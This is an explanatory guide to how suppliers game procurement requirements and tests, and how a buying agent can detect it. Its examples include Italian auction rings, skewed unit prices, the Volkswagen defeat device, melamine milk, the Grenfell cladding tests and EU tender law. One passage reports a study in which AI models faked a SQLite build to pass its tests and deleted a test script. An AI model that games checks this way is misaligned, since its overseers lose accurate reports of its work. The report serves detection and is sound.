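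High bids can get an honest rival flagged. If only B, C and D are competing, one extra bid of €400 raises the threshold to €294.75. B's €290 bid then falls below it and is flagged, which leaves C as the cheapest unflagged offer.

Such manipulation was widespread in Italy's average-bid auctions. *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) explains that each firm could submit only one bid, so some firms set up shell companies to submit more, while others formed bidding rings. One man convicted of rigging auctions in Turin recalled outsiders arriving "with 20, 30 or 40 bids". In the northern Italian roadwork auctions that Conley and Decarolis studied, an average of 51 firms bid under the average-bid rule, compared with 7 under the lowest-price rule.

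Conley and Decarolis also developed tests to detect these groups. The tests measure how far a group's bids shift the threshold and how often its members enter the same auctions, and compare both with groups of similar firms. In 276 auctions from the Turin court case, they found systematic evidence of coordination for seven of the eight cartels; the eighth had rarely coordinated its bids. They also applied the tests to 802 other auctions and found signs that coordinated groups had affected at least 30% of them. A buying agent could run similar tests for an authority that buys often, but a single tender with four bids doesn't contain enough data.

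Manipulation achieves less when a flag only starts an inquiry. In most of the systems the OECD surveyed, buyers can't exclude a low bid before the bidder has had a chance to justify it. B would survive the €400 trick under such a rule, but the rule doesn't help with A at €265, which no longer looks cheap enough to investigate.

### Item prices that depend on a quantity

Many contracts cover several items, and the buyer can only estimate how much of each it will need. It ranks the offers by their total price at the estimated quantities, but pays for the actual quantities. A supplier that expects the buyer to need more of one item than estimated can set a high price on that item and low prices on the rest.

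Suppose the school authority puts out a separate contract for fitting and servicing the purifiers. It expects 200 installations and 100 repair visits, but dusty classrooms will need 300 repair visits.

| | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Price per installation | €50 | €10 |
| Price per repair visit | €50 | €120 |
| Total at the estimated quantities | €15,000 | €14,000 |
| Total at the actual quantities | €25,000 | €38,000 |

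Y wins by €1,000 and ends up costing €13,000 more. Every price in its offer is genuine and no requirement forbids it.

An agent can find the problem without knowing how many visits there will be, by working out how far each quantity would have to change before a different supplier became the cheapest. Here the totals are equal at about 114 visits, so Y is the better offer only if visits exceed the authority's estimate by no more than about 14%. If nobody can vouch that the estimate is that accurate, the agent should flag Y.

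The best early evidence on this practice comes from auctions in which the bidders pay. *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001) studies firms bidding for the right to cut timber, with a price for each species. In one example, the Forest Service estimates that a tract is half Douglas fir and half western hemlock, while a firm's own survey puts the share of fir at 60%. A bid of $100 for each species and a bid of $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock both average $100 on the Forest Service's estimate, but the firm expects to pay only 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $150 = $90 with the second. Because these bidders pay, they put the high price on the species they expect to be scarcer than estimated, whereas a supplier, who is paid, puts it on the items it expects the buyer to need more of than estimated.

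Firms bidding in 697 timber auctions in Oregon and Washington evidently knew things about the timber that the Forest Service didn't. The winner had skewed its bid in the profitable direction 58% of the time. When the official estimate was off by more than 2.5 percentage points, substantial skews in the profitable direction outnumbered those in the unprofitable direction by 233 to 138, compared with 87 to 82 when the estimate was more accurate.

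The seller lost little from this. When the estimate was less accurate, bidders competed harder and raised their total bids, which returned most of their gain to the seller. Athey and Levin found no statistically significant loss of revenue from larger errors. This protection depends on several bidders spotting the error, and in the repair contract only Y may have done so.

In a 2023 study of Massachusetts bridge contracts, Bolotnyy and Vasserman found skewed prices in purchasing too. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, contractors put high prices on items whose quantities tended to exceed the state's estimates and low prices on those that tended to fall short. Winning bidders did this most strongly, but those placed second to fifth did it too.

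Rejecting every skewed offer as gaming would be a mistake. The contractors also put lower prices on items whose quantities were hard to predict, which reduced their risk and let them bid less overall. In Bolotnyy and Vasserman's simulations, making contractors bid one fixed sum for the whole job would raise the state's spending by 42% in the median auction. A fixed sum remained substantially more expensive even on the assumption that contractors had caused every profitable overrun themselves.

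Better estimates may not save money either. Microeconomic Insights reports that spending would rise by nearly 2% if bidders knew the exact quantities. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023), reporting on the same study of 440 projects, wrote that more predictability could cut the price of a typical auction by 14.5%. That figure doesn't account for bidders no longer making mistakes that now benefit the state, or for a different set of firms bidding.

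Skewed prices are most useful to the school authority as a check on its estimates. If three suppliers all charge a lot for repair visits and little for installation, they probably expect more than 100 visits, and the authority should recheck its estimate. Skewed prices are more worrying when the supplier can influence the quantity. In Massachusetts, a state manager supervises the site and has to approve changes, but a repair firm may be the only one to judge whether a purifier needs another visit.

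### What the purchase costs over five years

The purchase price is only part of what a buyer pays. Suppose each purifier needs one new filter a year, and a filter costs €180 for A's machine and €70 for B's. The cost per classroom is the purchase price plus the filters:

- A: €180 + 5 × €180 = €1,080
- B: €290 + 5 × €70 = €640

The two machines cost the same after one filter (€360), and A costs more from then on. Over five years in 200 classrooms, A costs €88,000 more than B, which is more than the total purchase price of the B machines (€58,000).

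The finer assumptions barely affect the result. Discounting future costs at 3% a year only changes the totals to about €1,004 and €611. Electricity matters even less. If one machine drew 20 watts more than the other for 1,200 hours a year, it would use an extra 24 kilowatt-hours, which would cost €6 a year at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The result depends mainly on the filters' prices and lifetimes, so the agent should demand evidence for those figures.

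This check catches a different kind of gaming from the noise problem. A supplier that sells a cheap machine and makes its money on filters that only it produces could pass even the finished requirement, which doesn't limit the price of filters. But the check would have missed Offer A if A's filters had cost €40, because its five-year total would have been €380 and it would have looked like a bargain. The agent can account for both problems by comparing what each offer costs to supply the same amount of clean air. With €180 filters, the four A machines that a classroom would need at low speed cost €4,320 over five years.

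The buyer can also count this cost when choosing the winning offer. The OECD notes that the European Union's 2014 procurement directive lets public buyers choose by cost-effectiveness instead of price alone. The authority would then have to ask for filter prices in the offers and hold suppliers to them, because a supplier that wins on cheap filters could otherwise raise the price the following year.

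### One question with a binding answer

The other checks can only raise a suspicion. To settle it, the agent can ask the supplier, on terms that make the answer part of the contract. For the purifiers, a suitable question is:

> At which fan setting does your machine clean at least 300 m³/h, and how loud is it at that setting, measured one metre away?

If A's supplier truthfully answers that the noise is 62 dB, the authority learns that the machine is useless to it. If the supplier evades the question, the combination stays unknown. The supplier could also lie, but while its earlier statements were true and carried no risk, a false answer would be a broken promise that anyone with a sound meter could expose.

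Whether that deters the supplier depends on how likely it is to be found out. If the lie succeeds, the supplier earns €30 on each of 200 machines, or €6,000. If the authority discovers the lie and gets its money back, the supplier loses the €30,000 it spent making the machines (assuming it can't resell them). Lying pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. The chance is well above that if the authority tests a machine on delivery, but it may not be if the authority files the answer and never measures anything.

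The agent should ask only one question, because each further question takes up honest suppliers' time and a long list makes it easier for an evasive supplier to answer something else. It should ask about what the other checks have left open, and ask every remaining supplier the same question so that the answers are comparable. The answer has to come from someone with the authority to commit the supplier, since a selling agent may write whatever seems likely to win.

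An agent that asks a precise question learns only about the gap the question describes. If the checks have made the agent suspicious but haven't shown what is wrong, it can ask a more open question: "In which ordinary classroom conditions would your machine not clean 300 m³/h at 45 dB or less?" The answer can reveal problems the buyer hasn't thought of, such as a filter that clogs. But a vague reply is hard to enforce, so an open question is a poor choice when the buyer already knows what to ask.

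### How many flags are right

All the checks sometimes flag good offers. Suppose that 10% of offers are gamed, and that a check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 offers, it flags 80 of the 100 gamed ones and 90 of the 900 good ones, so 80 of the 170 flags, or 47%, are correct. If 2% of offers were gamed, the share of correct flags would drop to 14%.

A second check changes these numbers, depending on how the buyer combines the two.

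| Rule for flagging an offer | Gamed offers flagged, of 100 | Good offers flagged, of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Either of two independent checks flags it | 96 | 171 | 36% |
| Both of two independent checks flag it | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Both of two checks flag it, and their errors partly overlap | 72 | about 50 | 59% |

Requiring both checks to agree makes a flag much more reliable, but the buyer then misses 36 gamed offers instead of 20. The better rule depends on what happens after a flag. If the agent only asks a question, the buyer should act when either check raises a flag. Compared with requiring both, this catches 32 more gamed offers per 1,000 and leads to 194 more questions, which would cost €9,700 at €50 of staff time each. Any one of those gamed offers could cost the school authority the €36,000 it would spend on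 Offer A.

Mistaken flags do much more harm if they lead straight to rejection. In the Polish highway tenders, the road agency rejected 454 of 2,879 bids, or 16%. Pigoń and Seres found that small firms had significantly higher rejection rates, and that the prospect of rejection raised bids and kept firms from entering. They found no evidence that stricter screening led to faster completion. The agency rejected bids for many reasons, including weak finances and missing equipment, so the study provides little evidence about price checks in particular. But it does show that screening can raise the prices a buyer pays, even on contracts where the buyer rejects nobody.

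The last row of the table shows what happens if the second check repeats the first check's verdict half of the time and is otherwise independent. The share of correct flags falls from 88% to 59%. If the second check always repeated the first, it would add no information.

Two checks by one language model are likely to overlap in this way. The model has the same gaps in its knowledge of classrooms both times, and a sentence that led it to accept an offer once will probably do so again. Both checks may start from the same faulty input. If an earlier step has split "300 m³/h while making at most 45 dB" into two separate constraints, rereading that list can't restore the connection between them. Changing the prompt or giving the model a different role doesn't remove these shared sources of error.

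Running two checks on different models removes some of their shared errors, but using different evidence works better. A price comparison and a simulation of use can go wrong for unrelated reasons, because one relies on what rivals charge and the other on how the machine behaves. The buyer can measure how often the checks are wrong together by running them on past purchases whose outcomes it knows. If each check wrongly flags 10% of good offers and their errors are independent, both will flag the same good offer 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%.

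The 80% and 10% rates are assumptions, and a buyer shouldn't expect its own agent to match them. The experiments in markets with AI sellers measured how agents respond to false or persuasive claims, not whether they notice that a true offer misses the purpose. Until a buyer has tested its checks on offers with known gaps, it has no basis for treating a flag as more than a reason to inquire.

### Cheap for a good reason

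Some offers that look like gaming are what competition is supposed to produce. Three more invented offers, again made under the original wording, show how the authority can tell such offers from Offer A.

| Offer | What raises suspicion | Answer to the binding question | What the authority has found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, €180 | Low price, no fan setting | 62 dB at 320 m³/h | Gaming |
| E, €200, sold directly by the factory | Low price | 44 dB at 310 m³/h | Honest efficiency |
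| F, €150, a filter panel for the existing ventilation duct | Low price, no noise figure | 300 m³/h with no added noise, because it has no fan | Innovation |
| G, €230, with a full list of noise levels | Low price, 58 dB at 300 m³/h on the list | 58 dB at 300 m³/h | An ambiguous requirement |

E delivers the same result as B for less money. The price check flags it, but once the supplier has proven its answer, the authority has no reason to reject E, and doing so would cost it €90 a machine. The supplier may have cheaper labour, a better design or unsold stock, and the authority doesn't need to know which.

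F is harder for an agent to judge because the checks assume a machine with a fan. The blank in the noise row looks suspicious, but F has no fan, so there is nothing to measure. The agent has to set aside its list of expected facts and judge F by the purpose, which is clean air while pupils can hear the teacher. The answer may also vary by building. If only 120 of the 200 classrooms have a suitable duct, F is an excellent offer for those rooms and worthless for the others.

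Conti and Naldi report that, under the European Union definition of an abnormally low offer, a bidder can justify a low price by an economical construction method, its technical solution, exceptionally favourable conditions or the originality of its proposal. But A's supplier could also point to its technical solution, an inexpensive fan. A supplier therefore also has to show that whatever makes its product cheap doesn't stop it from serving the buyer's purpose.

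G's machine is as unsuitable as A's, but G's supplier listed the noise at every setting and took "at most 45 dB" to apply to the lowest one, as a reasonable reader might. The supplier's motive doesn't matter for this purchase, because a teacher would have to talk over 58 dB either way. It does affect what the authority should learn from the offer. A single supplier that hides the relevant figure may be exploiting a gap in the requirement, but if several disclose it and read the requirement the same way, the wording is unclear.

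Often the agent won't be able to tell whether a supplier left out the fan setting to hide it or copied a line from its catalogue without thinking. The agent should report what it can establish, which is that the machine exceeds 45 dB at the required rate and that the offer didn't mention this. Accusing the supplier of gaming would require knowing its intentions, which none of the six checks measures.

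## Testing the product when the supplier knows the test

The authority can check a supplier's answer to the binding question by measuring a machine. But a test is also a written requirement. Its procedure fixes which machine the laboratory measures, at what setting, for how long and with what instrument. A supplier that knows the procedure can build a product that does well under it and badly under other conditions. Offer A could earn its two genuine certificates this way, one at each fan speed.

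### Products that recognise the test

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. Their managers realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. Regulators measured emissions by running a car on rollers through speed patterns they had published. Volkswagen later admitted, in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, that its engineers had written software to recognise those patterns. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

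The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) reports that about 590,000 of the cars were sold in the US and that they emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Cheating also made the cars more attractive. The larger engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, more boot space and longer service intervals. When parts began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They made the software check for steering as well, because the steering wheel stays still during a dynamometer test.

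The scheme came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted far more than they did in the laboratory. Regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and for more than 18 months the company blamed innocent technical faults.

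The laboratory readings were genuine and met the limit, so the test results were literal compliance. Volkswagen committed fraud by leaving the software out of its applications to regulators and certifying that the cars complied. US law banned "defeat devices", which weaken emissions controls in normal driving without a good reason, such as protecting the engine. It also required manufacturers to describe and justify every component that adjusted the controls. A buyer whose specification contains only a limit and a test procedure has no such rules. The school authority could require suppliers to declare anything that makes a machine behave differently in a test than in a classroom.

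AI agents can now build products of this kind by themselves. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models Linux administration tasks and tested the results automatically. One task was to compile SQLite, a database program. GPT-5 Mini couldn't do it, so it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the right answers to the specific queries in the test. It also created dummy files to satisfy a second check. In another task, GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns and then deleted the test script.

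The fake program complied literally with the tests, and the model had written down its plan to satisfy them. A supplier that delivered it as a working database would be committing fraud. An AI judge found gaming in about 9% of GPT-5 Mini's tasks and 8% of GPT-5.2's, but in only 0.5% of Grok 4 Fast's. Grok 4 Fast never opened the test files, but it also gave up early on hard tasks, so its low rate may be due as much to giving up as to not knowing the tests. Warnings did little to prevent gaming. GPT-5.2 gamed most when its instructions both warned that reviewers would note gaming and threatened to terminate it if it failed too many tests, although ten runs per condition are too few to be sure of the difference.

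A software buyer can keep the test files out of the agent's reach and write new queries for each delivery. This is easy for SQLite, because the buyer can send the same random queries to the delivered program and to a genuine copy and compare the answers. A program that handles only the published queries will fail almost at once.

### Milk that tested as protein

Volkswagen's software had to detect when a test was taking place, but a supplier can game a test without detecting it if the test measures a stand-in for the quality the buyer wants. In 2008, Chinese investigators found that milk suppliers had diluted their milk with water and added melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics. The dairies' standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, which makes up a steady share of protein, and multiplying the result by 6.38. The nitrogen in melamine therefore raised the protein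 reading.

Melamine is about 67% nitrogen, and the test estimates protein by multiplying nitrogen by 6.38, so each gram of melamine registers as about 4.3 grams of protein. If milk has 3 grams of protein per 100 grams, adding one part water to three parts milk lowers that to 2.25 grams. Less than a fifth of a gram of melamine makes up the missing 0.75 grams on the test, but it doesn't make the milk more nourishing. Melamine also damages the kidneys. China's health ministry counted about 294,000 affected infants and linked six deaths to the milk.

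The nitrogen reading was accurate. If the dairies had required "a reading equivalent to 3% protein", the suppliers would have met the requirement. They committed fraud by selling the mixture as milk. Dairies could have caught it with a test that separates the protein from the rest of the milk before measuring the protein's nitrogen. Such a reading is much harder to fake, whereas a test for melamine would only lead suppliers to switch to another nitrogen-rich chemical.

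The purifier requirement had the same weakness until the authority stopped counting air that a machine moves without cleaning.

### A wall built to pass

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), part of the public inquiry's Phase 2 report, found that Celotex, which supplied insulation for the tower's outside walls, had arranged the product's fire test to get a pass.

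To sell combustible insulation for buildings taller than 18 metres, Celotex had to build a complete wall on a test rig, with cladding over the insulation, and set fire to it. The wall would fail if the temperature at certain sensors rose above 600°C. Celotex's first wall failed in February 2014, and its second passed in May. In the second wall, Celotex had put 6 mm fireproof magnesium oxide boards over those sensors. It covered the boards with 8 mm cladding panels and used 12 mm panels elsewhere, which kept the surface nearly flush.

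BRE, the organisation that ran the test, was supposed to compare the wall with its drawings. Nobody had updated the drawings, and the thinner panels left a conspicuous red band across the wall. BRE's photographs clearly showed the boards. Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that the BRE officer in charge knew about the boards, though he denied it. They also found that BRE had grown too close to its clients and had put its finances ahead of rigour and independence. Outside testing is therefore weak protection if the laboratory depends on the supplier for business.

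The test report didn't mention the boards, and later documents repeated the omission. A body representing local building inspectors issued a certificate that implied the insulation was suitable for tall buildings in general. A fire consultancy used the report to assess other wall designs. A buying agent could easily treat all three documents as separate evidence, although they rested on one test of a wall that nobody would build.

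The wall on the rig met the criteria, so the supplier complied with the letter of the test. But it deceptively described a different wall, and claimed that the insulation had passed when the result applied only to the whole system. An inquiry can't convict anyone of fraud, but Moore-Bick and colleagues call such claims "untrue and misleading".

The cladding panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. Their manufacturer, Arconic, passed off a genuine British fire test from 1997 as evidence about them, though the test was of an earlier panel with a different core and coating. In 2006, Arconic's British sales representative told colleagues in an email that the company had given customers certificates for products other than the ones it was selling them.

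### When the certificate is all the buyer has

Some buyers never see a test and rely on the supplier's word that one took place. NASA lost two scientific satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, because the protective shells around them failed to separate from their rockets. NASA announced in 2019 that it had traced both failures to faulty aluminium in a joint that was meant to break apart. The manufacturer, Sapa Profiles, had altered the results of tensile tests. *Faulty Materials Caused Two Launch Failures* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2019) explains that in these tests a machine slowly stretches a metal sample until it tears and measures the force.

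The figures on the certificates in this case were false, so the supplier did not comply even literally. The Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* describes a scheme that lasted 19 years and included thousands of falsified certificates for hundreds of customers. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud, according to the Department of Justice, but it disputes NASA's account of the launch failures.

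NASA put its loss at more than $700 million. The company agreed to pay $46 million to NASA, the Department of Defense and others, less than 7% of that loss. A buyer shouldn't count on recovering its losses from a supplier whose part costs little but can destroy something expensive. NASA said it does some testing of its own but can't retest every component, so it has to choose which ones to retest.

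### Who picks the sample, and how large it should be

If the supplier chooses the machine for the test, it can send one that its engineers have tuned by hand. The authority should choose the machine instead, for example by drawing serial numbers at random from the supplier's stock. It should also check machines from the delivery before accepting it, since the supplier may ship machines that differ from the one tested.

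Suppose 5% of a supplier's machines are bad. The chance that *n* machines chosen at random are all good is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, so a test of 20 machines would find nothing wrong 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad machine, the authority would have to test 59.

These figures assume a very large stock. In a delivery of 200 machines with exactly 10 bad ones, each good machine the authority tests raises the share of bad ones among the rest. A sample of 20 would miss all the bad ones 34% of the time, and the authority would need to test 51 machines for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing that many, about a quarter of the delivery, would make sense only if the test were cheap or a bad machine were dangerous.

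Sampling protects against faults that vary from one machine to the next, such as a badly fitted filter, but not against a flaw in the design. Every one of A's machines has the same flaw, so a single test of the cleaning rate at 45 dB or less would expose it, while even two hundred tests at top speed would miss it. An authority that can run only a few tests should therefore usually test under more conditions before it tests more machines.

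The buyer should also appoint and pay the laboratory, receive the report directly, and ask for photographs of what the laboratory tested. The buyer needs to know about failed attempts too, because a supplier can test a product several times and send only the report of a pass. If a bad product has a 10% chance of passing by luck, testing it five times gives a 41% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Celotex made a second set of slides about its product, "for general business use", that left out the failed test and the fireproof boards.

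### When secrecy reduces gaming

The buyer must also decide how much to tell suppliers about the test. A supplier that doesn't know the test conditions has a reason to build a machine that works in all the conditions it might be tested in, just as students who don't know the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this reasoning holds. In their model, an agent works on two tasks for a principal, who can measure the results but not the effort. Here the agent is a supplier, the principal is a buyer, and the tasks are two qualities of a purifier. One quality is cheaper for the supplier to improve, but only the supplier knows which. If it puts effort *e*₁ into the cheaper quality and *e*₂ into the dearer one, its cost is:

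½(*e*₁ + λ*e*₂)²

λ is at least 1 and shows how much dearer the second quality is. The buyer wants both qualities, since a quiet machine that doesn't clean is as useless as a loud one that does.

If the buyer announces that it will reward both qualities equally, the supplier puts all its effort into the cheaper one. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published linear formulas, which pay a fixed amount per unit of each quality, can get both kinds of supplier to work on both qualities, even if the supplier can choose which formula applies.

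The alternative is to commit to a coin toss. The buyer publishes two formulas, each of which favours one quality, and reveals which one applies only after the supplier has done the work. A supplier that dislikes risk will then improve both qualities, so that it earns something whichever way the coin falls. In the simplest version, the buyer pays β per unit for one quality and nothing for the other. If there is no measurement error and the supplier works on both, the gap between its efforts is:

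*e*₁ − *e*₂ = ln λ / (*r*β)

*r* measures how strongly the supplier dislikes risk. The table shows the effect when the second quality costs 25% more (λ = 1.25). The average reward per unit is the same in every row.

| What the buyer announces | Dislike of risk, *r* | Effort on cheaper quality | Effort on dearer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 per unit for each quality | Any | 4.50 | 0 |
| 9 per unit for one, by coin toss | 0.005 | 4.09 | 0 |
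| 9 per unit for one, by coin toss | 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.68 |
| 9 per unit for one, by coin toss | 0.05 | 2.05 | 1.56 |

Secrecy here reduces total effort and means the buyer has to compensate the supplier for the risk. This compensation is about 3.6% of the supplier's expected reward when *r* is 0.01, but less than 1% when *r* is 0.05, because a more cautious supplier balances its efforts, so less of its reward depends on the toss.

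In the full model, secrecy is the worse choice if the buyer already knows which quality is cheaper, if the supplier hardly minds risk, or if the buyer doesn't much need both qualities together. It beats every published linear formula in three situations:

- The supplier finds one quality only slightly cheaper than the other.
- The supplier strongly dislikes risk, and measurements are accurate.
- Measurement errors are small, or they affect both qualities alike, so that rewarding both would do little to even them out.

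A large manufacturer with thousands of customers may care little about the risk on one school contract, so the coin toss would barely change its design. But Ederer and colleagues assume that rewards rise steadily with quality, whereas a buyer can reject a machine outright if it fails. Suppose ten classroom conditions matter and the authority can afford to test two. If it names the two in advance, a supplier can ignore the other eight. If it picks them at random, a supplier that ignores one condition has a 20% chance of being caught, and one that ignores five has a 78% chance. Both chances are above one in six, the point at which lying about noise stopped being profitable even for a supplier that doesn't mind risk.

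In the model, secrecy also helps only if the published formulas are kept simple. If the buyer could publish a rule of any complexity, some open rule would do better than the coin toss. The authority's finished requirement is a rule of this kind, since a machine gets no credit unless it is quiet and effective at the same fan setting. A buyer that knows about a gap should close it openly and save secrecy for the gaps it can't foresee.

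### Publishing the property and drawing the conditions

Suppliers have good reasons to want disclosed tests. An honest manufacturer can't design for a standard it hasn't seen, and it may raise its price or decline to bid if an unexpected test could lose it the contract. Secret tests also favour suppliers with a friend in the purchasing office. An official who chooses the test after seeing the offers can pick one that a disliked supplier will fail, and that supplier can't show that the choice was unfair. Suppliers also learn what a secret test contains the first time the buyer uses it.

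A buyer can meet most of these objections by publishing the property it wants and the range of test conditions, leaving only the exact conditions unspecified. US regulators turned to this approach after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violations on 18 September 2015 (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). A week later, an EPA letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), told all manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard ones. The emissions limit stayed public, but the agency could use any driving pattern or conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". The letter also reminded manufacturers that they had to supply production vehicles on request, and warned that the extra tests could take more time.

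The school authority could publish its finished requirement and say that the laboratory will test each machine in a room of 150 to 250 cubic metres, with a filter that has already run for up to 1,200 hours in classroom air. After the deadline for offers, the authority would draw one room size and one filter age at random in front of the suppliers, and use them for every machine it tests. This would prevent suppliers from tuning a machine to the exact test and officials from choosing conditions to suit a favourite. Suppliers would have more reason to trust a draw with numbered balls than one made by an AI agent, though either could be used.

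The authority also has to publish how it will treat measurement errors. B's machine makes 44 dB, just under the limit of 45. If readings err in either direction with a standard deviation of 1 dB, a single reading would wrongly fail B about 16% of the time. Averaging three independent readings would cut that to about 4%, and A's machine, which makes 62 dB at the full cleaning rate, would still fail.

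## Deciding what to do with a suspect offer

A laboratory test can show that Offer A's machine makes 62 dB at the rate the school authority needs, but the authority still has to decide what to do with the offer, often before it has any test results. Its options range from asking a question to cancelling the tender, though the law rules out some of them if the authority is a public body.

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
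|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | Cheap, and lets an honest supplier fill in a missing fact | The supplier may evade the question or lie |
| Accept with a binding condition | Keeps the low price and shifts some risk to the supplier | The buyer may learn the truth late and fail to recover its money |
| Test before award | Settles anything measurable | Costs money and time |
| Reject | Keeps a bad offer out | May throw away a good one, and needs a lawful reason |
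| Cancel and reissue a corrected requirement | Closes the gap for everyone, and an honest supplier can bid again | Causes delay, and suppliers may have learned each other's prices |

The agent can also refer the offer to a person at any point. This is most useful when the facts are clear but their meaning isn't, as with the filter panel that had no noise figure because it had no fan.

A clarification should show what the supplier has already offered. If A's supplier answered by substituting a quieter machine, it would be making a new offer after the deadline, which its rivals couldn't do.

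### What each mistake costs

Suppose the authority can't test and has to choose between A and B. If it accepts A and the offer is gaming, it writes off €36,000 and buys B anyway. If it rejects A and the machine would have served the purpose, it pays €58,000 instead of €36,000 and loses a saving of €22,000. With *p* as the probability of gaming, rejecting A is better when:

36,000*p* > 22,000(1 − *p*)

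That is true when *p* is above 22,000/58,000, or 38%.

This is also A's discount, since €180 is 38% less than €290. The two figures match whenever the buyer would lose the whole price of a bad product and then buy the good one. At €265, the price at which A passed the Spanish formula, the discount is 9%, so the authority should reject the offer if the probability of gaming is above 9%. A supplier that raises its price to avoid suspicion also gives the buyer less reason to risk buying from it.

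The table applies the calculation to the flag rates from the earlier example, in which a check caught 80% of gamed offers and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones.

| Evidence | Probability of gaming | Expected loss if accepted | Expected loss if rejected | Most a decisive test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet, 10% of offers gamed | 10% | €3,600 | €19,800 | €3,600 |
| One flag, 2% of offers gamed | 14% | €5,040 | €18,920 | €5,040 |
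| At the threshold | 38% | €13,680 | €13,640 | €13,640 |
| One flag, 10% of offers gamed | 47% | €16,920 | €11,660 | €11,660 |
| Flags from two independent checks, 10% gamed | 88% | €31,680 | €2,640 | €2,640 |

A decisive test is worth most near the threshold, where the authority is least sure what to do. A decisive test that costs €5,000 pays for itself when the probability of gaming is between 14% and 77%. An imperfect test that missed 10% of gamed offers and failed 5% of good ones would still be worth about €11,600 at the threshold. A question that costs €50 in staff time is worth asking at almost any probability, even if the answer settles the matter only occasionally.

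The threshold depends on how much the authority would lose by wrongly accepting A. If a binding answer from the supplier gave the authority an 80% chance of getting its money back, wrongly accepting A would cost €7,200 on average and the threshold would rise to 75%. If instead a failed purchase cost another €20,000 in staff time and disruption, the threshold would fall to 28%.

Cancelling the tender is often better than either accepting or rejecting the suspect offer. Suppose rerunning the tender costs €4,000 and every supplier repeats its price. Cancelling is then better than accepting A's offer if the probability of gaming is above 11%, and better than rejecting it if that probability is below 82%, because an honest A can win the second time. The advantage shrinks if the first round's prices have become public. B could raise its price to €299, knowing that C had bid €300, and an honest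 A could bid €285.

### Why a public buyer can't simply use the threshold

A public authority generally may not reject an offer for failing a requirement it never published. Suppliers need to know what they are competing on, and an official who could add requirements after seeing the offers could choose one that only a favoured supplier meets. So a 47% chance that an offer misses an unwritten purpose is not a lawful reason to reject it, and even certainty may not be enough. The authority can still use the threshold for decisions within its discretion, such as whether to pay for a test.

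Article 56 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires an authority to verify that the winning tender meets the requirements in the published documents. If information seems incomplete or wrong, the authority may ask the supplier to clarify it, provided that it treats all suppliers equally and national law doesn't forbid this. Article 67(4) forbids award criteria that give the authority unrestricted freedom of choice, and requires the authority to verify the accuracy of suppliers' information and proof when in doubt.

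Article 69 of *Rules on Public Contracts* covers abnormally low tenders. The authority must ask the supplier to explain the price and may reject the tender only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for it. It must reject a tender that is abnormally low because the supplier breaks environmental, social or labour law. EU law doesn't define "abnormally low". Local Government Lawyer's *How should contracting authorities deal with abnormally low tenders?* explains that countries and authorities choose their own method of calculation, but that an authority must investigate if it suspects a tender is abnormally low. In *Veridos GmbH v Ministar na vatreshnite raboti na Republika Bulgaria* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Bulgarian rule that applied to tenders more than 20% below the mean of the others, if there were at least three tenders. A's price is 41%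 below the mean of its three rivals, so A would have to explain its price under this rule.

Under the original wording, none of this would rule out A, because its supplier can prove both figures with genuine certificates and explain the price by its inexpensive fan. The directive also lets an authority exclude a firm that negligently provides misleading information likely to influence the award. The authority could argue that "320 m³/h, 44 dB" is misleading, but the supplier would reply that it had answered exactly what the authority asked. Exclusion is also a heavier penalty than rejection, because it applies to the firm and can last up to three years.

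The authority's better argument is that any sensible supplier would have understood the two figures to apply together. EU courts ask how a reasonably well-informed and diligent bidder would read the documents. If a court agreed, A would fail a requirement the authority had published. But G's supplier openly read the noise limit as applying to the lowest fan setting, which suggests the wording was unclear. If the authority doubts it would win this argument, it should cancel and reissue the requirement.

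**United Kingdom.** Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, whose award rules took effect in February 2025, the winning tender has to satisfy the authority's requirements as described in the tender documents. An authority may disregard a tender if it considers the price abnormally low, but it must first give the supplier a chance to show that it can perform the contract for that price. If the supplier shows this, the tender stays in the competition. A's supplier could do so easily, since it makes €30 on each machine. Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a nutshell* notes a change from the earlier British rules, under which an authority had to ask for an explanation whenever a price looked abnormally low. An authority now has to ask only before it disregards the tender, so an agent could accept A without asking about its price.

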